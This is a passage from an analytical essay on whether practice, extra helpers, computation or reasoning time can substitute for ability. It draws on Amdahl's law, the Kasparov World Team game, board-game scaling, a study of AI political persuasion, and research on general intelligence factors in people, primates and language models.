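If so, a large amount of practice could still be worthwhile. Suppose that dealing with colleagues involves 100 components, and that Agnes is ten attempts behind Bruno on each, like the student who starts at 55 per cent. At ten minutes an attempt, with good feedback every time, she would catch up after about 167 hours. That would be far too long for a single vote, which she can reason through in two evenings, or four hours. But she needs another four hours for every new colleague, so practice takes less time overall if she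 faces at least 42 votes. Her exchange rate with Bruno therefore depends on how often she expects to use the skill. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much less favourable, since a colleague gives worse feedback than a tutoring program.

The comparison also leaves out Bruno's own practice, because his ten minutes don't include the thousands of conversations he has had since childhood. He may have had more of them than Agnes because he enjoyed them more. If he is ahead only because he has practised more, the exchange rate of 25 reflects that difference in practice, and he might be no quicker than she is at learning something new to both of them. The AI researcher François Chollet tries to separate practice from the ability to learn by proposing to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

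Some evidence suggests that people are alike in at least one kind of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people picked up patterns in sequences of movements without trying to, and nobody was consistently better than anyone else. The same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. If Bruno learned to read faces in this unconscious way, Agnes might be able to learn it about as fast as he did. But reading faces is very different from following a sequence of movements, and the researchers say their sample may not have included people with unusual talent or difficulty, which Agnes and Bruno could easily have.

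## Adding more minds or more computing power

Agnes could also ask for help. Ten ordinary people working together are a small version of what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is extra computation. Organisations can hire many people and buy a lot of computation, so it matters how much ability this adds.

### Work that splits and work that doesn't

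Suppose that Agnes spends 180 of her 250 minutes reading the notes of earlier meetings, 60 turning what she finds into three explanations and a question, and 10 talking to the colleague. The reading splits easily, and with nine helpers it takes 18 minutes. The rest doesn't split, so with n people the whole task takes

T(n) = 70 + 180/n minutes.

Ten people finish in 88 minutes, and no number of people can finish in less than 70. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Agnes's exchange rate with Bruno falls from 25 to about 9 in elapsed time, but in hours of work it stays at 25, or rises if the helpers need a briefing.

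Splitting the reading can also lose information. Perhaps the colleague mentioned her team's workload in March and turned down a small project in June. Neither detail means much alone, so the helpers who read the March and June notes may both leave it out of their summaries. Agnes would have connected the two if she had read everything herself. A task splits well when people can tell what matters in their own part without knowing the rest.

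### The world against Kasparov

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, whom most people regarded as the world's best chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Many commentators thought the World Team's position was at least equal after 14 moves, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

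Voting alone does not explain how well the team played, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the voters in a similar match in 1996. This time the organisers provided a discussion board and four young analysts, and allowed about two days for each pair of moves. One of the analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a growing tree of possible continuations and added the suggestions and refutations that others posted. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even on the 18th, when the other three analysts preferred something else.

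Players can divide the work of exploring continuations because a refutation found by one is useful to all. But the results were valuable only because Krush put them together in one place. The game cannot be used to calculate how many ordinary players would equal Kasparov, since the World Team also had help from grandmasters and chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two advisers.

### Reasoning in small pieces

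The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a more extreme division of labour, in which each judge saw only a small part of an argument. For each argument, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

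Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the group accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other rules gave between 55 and 67 per cent. The group made about 32 judgements per argument, yet its answers were less reliable than those one person could get by reading a one-page review. Ought's long-term aim was to check arguments too long or too specialised for any one judge, and that comparison would not be available for them.

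Many of the errors occurred because the evidence was spread through the text. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made it clear that they were adults, but no short quotation did. In another case, a whole paragraph showed that the critic liked a film, although the critic said little about its quality in any single sentence. Signs of a colleague's reluctance may be spread across a meeting in the same way, and Bruno's advantage would then depend on having been there for all of it.

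Notes can pass on some of the context, as they did for Turing's imaginary worker, who had a known procedure to follow. In 2018, programmers tried something similar without a known procedure. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed notes and code to someone new. They solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document.

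If a problem needs W minutes of useful work, and each person has h minutes but spends r of them catching up, then

number of people = W / (h − r).

The relay needs 12 people to do an hour of useful work in ten-minute turns if each person spends five minutes catching up, and 60 if each spends nine. If catching up takes all ten minutes, no number of people is enough. The same participant made the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

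A single AI model can also work in steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, an early language model, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets and measured the percentage it answered correctly.

| Levels of nesting | Answering in one go | Working step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 |

Working in steps helped greatly at every level, but accuracy still fell as the problems got deeper because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Current models can do such sums easily, but their accuracy falls in the same way on longer tasks unless they can detect and correct their mistakes.

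### Ten thousand agents

Mathematics is well suited to large groups because mistakes are unusually easy to detect when a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

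Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, which is about a century of nonstop work for one agent. A single agent might have finished sooner by avoiding work that the ten thousand duplicated, or it might have taken longer because it followed one bad idea for decades.

A reliable check lets a group benefit even from members who work separately. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A proof checker can then identify the successful attempt. Without such a check, someone would have to pick the right answer out of 10,000.

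The starting point of a search also matters. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a good hint, it could have saved more effort than thousands of extra agents, since even a short hint can greatly shorten a search. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof in November that needs no outside force, also with heavy use of AI, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

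### Exchanging training for thinking time

Developers can devote computation to building an AI model (training compute) or to running it while it answers (inference compute). Choosing between them is rather like Agnes's choice between practising for months and reasoning for two evenings before each vote.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used a method called AlphaZero to train about 200 neural networks of different sizes through self-play. A trained network selects promising moves and evaluates positions, and a search then looks ahead from those moves. More training improves the selection, while more inference compute lets the search examine more positions.

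Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and played them against each other. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much inference compute at the same playing strength. For players of equal strength,

inference compute ∝ 1 / (training compute)^1.18,

because 10^1.18 is about 15.

Whether more training is the better choice depends on how many moves the model will play. Suppose that training takes as much computation as a million moves. Ten times as much training adds nine million moves' worth of computation and cuts the computation for each move by 14/15, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves.

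Jones had expected inference compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute. His explanation for why it did better is that a search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But one kind of compute can replace the other only within limits. Once the search has shrunk to a single position, further training can't reduce it, and a given network's play stops improving once the search is large enough.

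In the same experiments, the ratio of compute needed for different tasks was close to constant. Each extra row and column of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. At intermediate levels of play, a given improvement in rating also required multiplying compute by about the same factor on every board, and a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. These results concern one learning method on one game at a time, so they don't show that the ratio between Hex and persuasion would be the same for two different minds.

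Board games are also unusually well suited to search. The rules are exact, so the program can try a move, see what follows and take it back, which Agnes can't do with a remark.

### Where extra reasoning helps less

How much extra inference compute helps current language models depends heavily on the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

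The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related questions, their average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, though this partly reflects the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues started only from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It is more relevant here that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

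One possible explanation is that reasoning can only use what a model has already extracted from the picture. If the model has wrongly registered steam above a mug, it can count the steaming mugs again and get the same wrong answer. Similarly, Agnes can spend an evening thinking about a remark she remembers, but not about a change of expression she never saw.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, giving them tools to inspect the images and run code. A question counted as correct only if a model got it right three times out of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 per cent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often per question. More intelligent models tended to use tools less. These results show that the amount of work a model does is a poor guide to how well it will do, but because they compare different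 models, they don't show what would happen if one model inspected the images more or less.

If extra reasoning helps much more with text than with pictures, a model with weak vision might match a better one on text by thinking for twice as long, but be unable to match it on pictures however long it thinks. The constant-ratio grade rules out this kind of variation.

### Scale and persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the most direct evidence on whether computation can replace social skill. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, the newest from early 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0-to-100 scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average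 final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive. The fitted gain was 1.59 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute (uncertainty range 1.07 to 2.13). Typical effects were around 10 points, so doubling that would take about two million times as much compute if the trend continued. The gain was similar (1.83 points) among models that the researchers had all adapted for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had adapted by their own methods, size made no reliable difference.

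This later adaptation, called post-training, often mattered more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the same gain would take about 160 times as much compute. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

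The researchers also increased persuasiveness by using more inference compute. They had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, then picked one using the scoring model they had trained to predict changes in belief. The last column below uses the fitted lines to convert the gain into the equivalent amount of training compute.

| Models | Gain from choosing among replies | Equivalent increase in training compute |
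|---|---|---|
| Open models adapted by the researchers | 2.32 points | about 19 times |
| Companies' own models | 0.63 points | about 2.5 times |

The second conversion is especially uncertain because size was a poor predictor for those models. Still, writing 12 or more replies was worth much less for the companies' models than for the open ones. The researchers suggest that the companies' models gave more consistent replies, so there was less variation to choose from. The exchange rate therefore varied considerably even within one task, whereas in Hex it was steady.

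The gain came from data as well as computation. The scoring model was useful because it had learned from tens of thousands of real reactions. Without that data, a system could write 12 replies but would have no good way to choose among them. Persuasion here depended on computation, data and training methods. These are all general resources, but they could not be traded for one another at a fixed rate, and adding more of one often helped less than choosing a better form of another.

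Social intuition in the ordinary sense seemed to matter surprisingly little. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The models were most persuasive when they offered many factual claims, though the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Offering many claims looks more like Agnes's approach than Bruno's. The result may be specific to political opinions, where new facts can sway someone who has not thought much about the issue, whereas the colleague already knows how much work the changeover would bring.

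### What one conversation can't show

The participants were strangers to the model, were paid to take part and had little to lose by changing their answers. Bruno had to persuade someone who would bear the burden of the decision and would remember whether he kept his promise to lend her two people. A rating on a scale also differs from a vote, because an average shift of ten points doesn't show how many people would act differently. Everyone could have moved slightly, or a few people could have moved a long way.

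The study compared AI systems with each other and with written messages, so it doesn't measure how a machine compares with a person like Bruno. It also didn't include opponents, whereas in an election or an office dispute, someone else is usually arguing for the other side, perhaps with the same AI system.

In the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. This is good evidence that the changes were not merely polite answers, but a single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect would also fade. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI outside a paid study.

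### Does persuasion have a low ceiling?

Some people think that more ability of any kind would add little to persuasion, because the limit lies in the listener. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, are sceptical of Bostrom's idea that social manipulation could be a superpower. They point out that an advantage in intelligence helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

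The dog is a poor comparison in one respect, because it can't follow an argument, whereas people often change their minds in response to one. The child is a better comparison, because a child who understands that it is someone else's turn may still hold on to the toy. An adult whose job depends on a decision may be just as unwilling to give way.

Barak and Edelman's second argument concerns chance. Sophisticated models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until it disappears. Barak and Edelman expect the same of plans that depend on many people over many years, because small unpredictable events accumulate. A very intelligent planner would then do hardly better than a sensible one.

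Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. In the same data, however, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Companies and voters also choose leaders for many other reasons, such as experience and connections, so the figures are weak evidence of what a much greater intelligence could do in the job.

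If there were a low limit on what persuasion could achieve, the best persuader would be easier to match. If the colleague will agree to a fair offer and nothing could persuade her to accept an unfair one, Agnes only has to find the fair offer to do as well as any persuader could. Agnes's score would then be more a measure of the colleague than of Agnes's own mind.

The main reply to Barak and Edelman is that a campaign can run over many conversations and doesn't need one long prediction. People teach dogs to give things up through patient training rather than argument. Someone who talks to a colleague every week can also change course after each conversation, without predicting in advance how they will all go.

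Chance matters less with many listeners, too. Suppose that one persuader has a 50 per cent chance of winning over each listener and another has a 55 per cent chance. The difference is barely noticeable with one listener. With 1,000 listeners who decide independently, the better persuader has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning a majority, while the other has about an even chance. In practice, a scandal or a recession can move everyone at once. Rivals can also campaign. Barak and Edelman add that people will have AI assistance of their own, which might help listeners check what they hear.

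Whether repeated contact can raise the ceiling depends partly on how its effects fade. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month. If the total shift shrinks to 40 per cent of its size every month, it never exceeds about 17 points, however long the campaign lasts. If instead the 40 per cent that survives the first month is permanent and the effects add up, ten conversations leave a lasting shift of 40 points. The one-month follow-up fits both possibilities equally well.

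## Whether abilities rise and fall together in people, animals and AI models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on mental tests, school marks and even ratings of "common sense" tended to go together, as Geary recounts in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* (2025). Psychologists summarise this tendency with the general factor, or g. Someone who is good with people but hopeless with accounts, or the reverse, may therefore be unusual. If most people were that uneven, a single score would be a poor guide to what anyone could do.

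### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a firm tests 500 employees on persuading people, checking accounts and planning a project. The table below gives an invented correlation for each pair of tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Persuading | Accounts | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accounts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
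| Column total | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Loading | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The simplest general score puts the three tests on a common scale and adds them up. A test's loading is its correlation with this general score. It equals the test's column total divided by the square root of the sum of all nine correlations (here √6, or about 2.45). The square of a loading is the share of the differences on that test that the general score accounts for, and the three squares average 67 per cent. In practice a computer weights the tests to make this average as large as possible, and the resulting score is the first principal component. In this example the weighting makes almost no difference. Factor analysis is a similar method designed to exclude whatever is peculiar to one test, such as luck on the day.

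If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Three completely unrelated tests would still give a share of 33 per cent. For a given average correlation, the share also falls as more tests are added. An average correlation of 0.33 gives about 50 per cent with four tests and 40 per cent with ten. Percentages from different sets of tests are therefore hard to compare without the correlations.

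A share of 67 per cent seems to support the measurement claim, but pairs like Agnes and Bruno can still be common. If scores follow bell curves and the correlation between the two skills is r, the chance that the better persuader of two random employees is also better at accounts is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of pairs, one employee is better at persuasion and the other is better at accounts.

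Even a perfect correlation would not establish the constant-ratio grade, in which one mind is slower than another by the same factor on every task. Suppose that anyone who takes twice as long as Bruno to make a plan takes eight times as long to persuade someone, and anyone who takes three times as long to make a plan takes 27 times as long to persuade someone. On a logarithmic scale the two sets of times correlate perfectly, and everyone ranks in the same order on both tasks. But the ratio between two people's times changes with the task.

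### The general factor in people

In people, the general factor, g, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017). With ten tests, this corresponds to an average correlation between tests of about 0.33. At that correlation, if two people were picked at random, the one who scored higher on one test would score lower on another nearly 40 per cent of the time.

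John B. Carroll, who had defined aptitude as the time a person needs to learn something, later reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. In 1993 he arranged human abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities such as arithmetic and geometry at the bottom, broad ones such as mathematical ability or the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in the middle, and g at the top. Geary writes that psychologists now accept a hierarchy of this kind, though they still disagree about what the top level is.

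The general factor, g, is a very reliable statistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. Burkart and colleagues write that g predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than any specific ability alone. None of this requires g to be a single thing in the brain. The cost of living is also a useful statistic, although it combines many separate prices.

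### Five explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested that it reflected how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information. Jensen's account fits the substitution claim best, because if people differed mainly in one overall processing speed, a slower person could make up for it by taking longer.

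In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can correlate without a general ability. If a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated elements and each test draws on 400 of them at random, any two tests will share about 160 elements, so their correlation will be about 160/400, or 0.4. Ten such tests give a general factor that accounts for 46 per cent of the differences in scores, slightly more than the usual figure for people. But someone who is strong in one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another, so there is no general resource that a person could lack or gain more of.

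In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary then makes it easier to follow and remember explanations. By adulthood the two abilities correlate, although they had no common cause at the start.

According to Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016), very different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, especially those that control attention and hold information in mind. This fits with working memory's average correlation of 0.72 with g. If the theory is right, Agnes might reduce her disadvantage on many tasks at once by using pencil and paper to supplement her memory, and this might take fewer resources than thinking for longer.

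The last explanation is genetic mutation. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complicated system usually make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm them all. People with more of these mutations would do somewhat worse at everything, even if every ability had its own mechanism. In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that test scores also correlate with health and height, which suggests that at least part of the pattern isn't specific to thinking.

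Training could in principle help decide between these accounts, because if one core ability causes g, improving it should improve performance on quite different tasks. Burkart and colleagues think that training working memory can sometimes raise general intelligence, while Arslan and colleagues cite a review which concluded that the existing studies can't establish this. The correlations themselves help little, since all five explanations predict positive correlations. Geary suggests that g may only be a summary of many differences in the brain, in which case two people could have the same g for different reasons.

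This uncertainty is tolerable for the measurement claim, because a score can rank people even if nobody knows what causes it, but it is a serious problem for the substitution claim. Extra time can make up for a slow mind, and notes for a weak memory, but it is much less clear what would make up for having the wrong 400 elements.

### Social skill and the general factor

Most sets of intelligence tests leave out social skill, so we can learn little about Bruno from the 40 per cent figure. Burkart and colleagues describe the relationship between social skill and general intelligence in people as "poorly understood".

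The autism research was unpromising for a close link, since Brewer and colleagues found that IQ was almost unrelated to understanding social scenes. One possible reason is that social tests are often short and unreliable, which weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that isn't due to chance. If the social test has a reliability of 0.5, the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9 and the true correlation between them is 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.34. Low reliability can't be the whole explanation, because IQ did predict scores on the physical scenes, and there were just as few of those. But many social scores were nearly perfect, which would also have hidden differences between people.

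In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found more direct signs of a separate social ability in young children. They analysed the scores of 105 children aged about two on 15 tasks and found separate factors for spatial, other physical and social tasks, but no clear general factor. Burkart and colleagues warn that the children's scores hardly varied on some tasks, which again makes correlations hard to detect.

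Particular social abilities can also fail on their own. Some people with prosopagnosia can't recognise their relatives' faces but reason normally. Such cases are compatible with a strong general factor, since g describes a tendency across many people and a rare exception barely changes it. But they do suggest that Bruno has several abilities, some of which he could lose without becoming worse at anything else.

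Social skill may also help to create general intelligence. In another commentary on the review, David Estes and Karen Bartsch argue that theory of mind is what allows children to learn so much from other people. A child who understands what a teacher is trying to show will learn arithmetic faster as well as get on better with the teacher. Theory of mind could therefore have begun as a specialised ability and still contribute to performance on almost every test. This would be an example of van der Maas's explanation, with a social ability providing much of the help.

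### Did intellect evolve for social life?

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes evolved the ability to solve difficult problems in laboratories when life in the wild seems to demand so little of them. He had spent two months watching gorillas, which had plenty of food and few predators and did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying others. One researcher who tried it couldn't work out in advance which stick to use or where to put it.

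Humphrey argued that the hard problems came from other members of the group. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour has to anticipate the response, then its own answer to that response, and so on, with the possibilities branching at each step. He compared this to chess. Each animal was also competing against others that were becoming cleverer, which would have favoured still greater cleverness. He thought the process would stop when animals were spending too much time settling social arguments.

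If Humphrey was right, Agnes checks accounts with an intellect that evolved for problems like Bruno's. It is also less surprising, if he was right, that careful reasoning can partly replace social intuition, because social life required careful reasoning from the start. But his evidence was mostly impressions, and testing the idea requires comparing many species.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species in this way in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of animals inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They took reports of deception from an existing collection. They then adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species.

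All five measures were positively correlated, at about 0.6 on average, and the first component accounted for 65 per cent of the differences between species. Tool use had the highest loading, at 0.88, and deception the lowest, at 0.74. Species whose members deceive each other more also tend to use more tools, which is hard to explain if social and technical abilities evolved separately. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

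The result supports only part of Humphrey's view. Social and practical intelligence go together across species, but the size of a species' social group had almost no relation to the general factor. Reader and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favour a purely social explanation. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina raise another difficulty in their commentary on Burkart and colleagues. Octopuses are good at solving problems, but often meet each other only to mate.

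The data have some weaknesses. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use. A few exceptional species can produce a strong correlation even if the others show no pattern. Observers also have to judge whether a monkey's behaviour counts as deception. Reader and colleagues' scores do agree with results from laboratory tests, which is reassuring because those tests don't depend on anecdotes from the field.

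### Children and apes

Humans may be an exception to the pattern across species. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones.

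This result fits the first section's definition of a specialised ability. A single speed for each species can't explain why two species tie on one kind of task but are far apart on another. The result doesn't contradict the general factor that Reader and colleagues found, because a factor across 62 species can be strong even if one further species departs from it.

However, the children were still early in a long development, whereas the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. Human adults easily outperform chimpanzees on physical problems too, and learn much of what they know about them from other people. An early advantage in one area may therefore turn into an advantage in nearly all of them. The children also benefited from having an experimenter of their own species.

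The choice of tasks also matters. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the same tests. But in Reader and colleagues' data, apes scored well above monkeys on average. Either the tests miss what makes apes different, or the field reports exaggerate it.

### General intelligence within a species

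Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence for a general factor both across species and among members of the same species, because the first could exist without the second. Within species, the evidence is strongest for mice. In most of the studies they list, a general factor accounted for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the differences between individual mice, and in some it also predicted how well the mice solved reasoning problems. That percentage is close to the human figure, which is a good reason not to treat the size of the factor as a sign of a species' intelligence.

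The results for primates are mixed. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) looked for a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Burkart and colleagues count the study as evidence for one, though it had only 22 animals. Another team found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, using a test that included social tasks, and scores were stable when most of the chimpanzees retook it two years later. But Herrmann and colleagues had earlier found no clear general factor in 106 chimpanzees with a very similar test. A study of 99 animals from seven primate species, led by Federica Amici, didn't find one either.

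Burkart and colleagues think these negative results reflect small samples and species that are too alike in general ability. They may be right, but Arslan and colleagues observe that the review contains no species in which a large, well-designed search for a general factor failed. Without such a case, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Amici and two colleagues prefer to explain the differences with several abilities, such as working memory and inference, each useful for many kinds of problem. Arden and Zietsch, who remark that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat", doubt that ranking species makes much sense.

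The review's most useful idea for understanding Bruno is that fast, effortless skills have two sources. Some skills, which Burkart and colleagues call primary modules, result directly from evolution, such as a kitten's tendency to pounce on small moving objects. Secondary modules are skills an individual first learned with effort, using general abilities, and then practised until they became automatic. The two look the same from the outside, but secondary modules should vary more between individuals and between groups with different experience.

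Bruno's ease with people is therefore weak evidence that he was born with a special mechanism for it. He may have developed this ease with the same general abilities that Agnes uses to write her notes.

### General factors among AI models

AI models seem to have a much stronger general factor than people. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks in 2024 and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one that accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

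*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these samples, comparing 4,272 models on 56 subjects from a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The typical correlation between two subjects, such as law and college physics, was 0.916. If we again assume bell curves, two models picked at random would swap order between two such subjects only about 13 per cent of the time.

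But 98 per cent of these models were variants that members of the public had made from a fairly small number of originals. Testing them is rather like testing thousands of people, nearly all from a few families of near-identical siblings. If one family is good at both law and physics, its members are counted as thousands of examples of the two abilities going together, although they really amount to only one.

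Release dates inflate the correlations too. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older. Newer AI models are similarly better than old ones at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data on 39 models from 2019 to 2025, release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the differences in scores on each of five benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the differences, and 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the effect of release date. That is still a strong factor, but it may partly reflect that models learn from much of the same text and that their developers aim for good scores on the same benchmarks.

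Model size may explain much of what is left. Kearns (2025) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appears to be a proxy for model size. If so, the general factor in AI models largely reflects how much developers spent on them. That would be better evidence for a resource-based measure than anything from human testing, because nobody knows what g consists of in people.

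However, it would not be evidence about social skill, because the five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis cover only general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. In the persuasion experiments, the size of companies' own models was a poor predictor of how persuasive they were.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using four benchmarks.

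| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that in the second period all the developers followed the same recipe of training larger models on more text, so the models differed mainly in scale. Developers then began to specialise, and the last period includes the first models trained to reason at length before answering. On this interpretation, the general factor was strong only while all developers spent their resources in the same way.

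The last period has only four models, too few to confirm this explanation. Krakauer tested the results for the middle periods by shuffling the scores so that the benchmarks were no longer related. With seven models, the shuffled scores still gave a first component above 64 per cent about one time in 20, and such chance results are more common with four. The last figure is therefore compatible with no general factor at all, and also with one as strong as before. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent.

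A fall could also happen without any specialisation. Correlations shrink when the models in a sample are more alike. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and a new group has only a fraction u of the original spread on one of the tests, the correlation in the new group will be

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, and cutting the spread to a quarter reduces it to 0.46. These figures are close to the ones in the table. By the last period, scores on several of the benchmarks were approaching the maximum, which leaves less room for models to differ. The match may be a coincidence, but reduced spread needs to be ruled out as the cause of the lower correlations before anyone concludes that general ability has split into separate abilities.

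Krakauer's second argument for specialisation is that after he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But a negative average is almost inevitable when all the loadings are nearly equal, because removing the general factor then amounts to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

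Within that average, competition mathematics and advanced science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were simple arithmetic problems and programming (0.53), while simple arithmetic and advanced science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). There may well be two groups of abilities below the general factor, much like the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

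### Whether people and models share a scale

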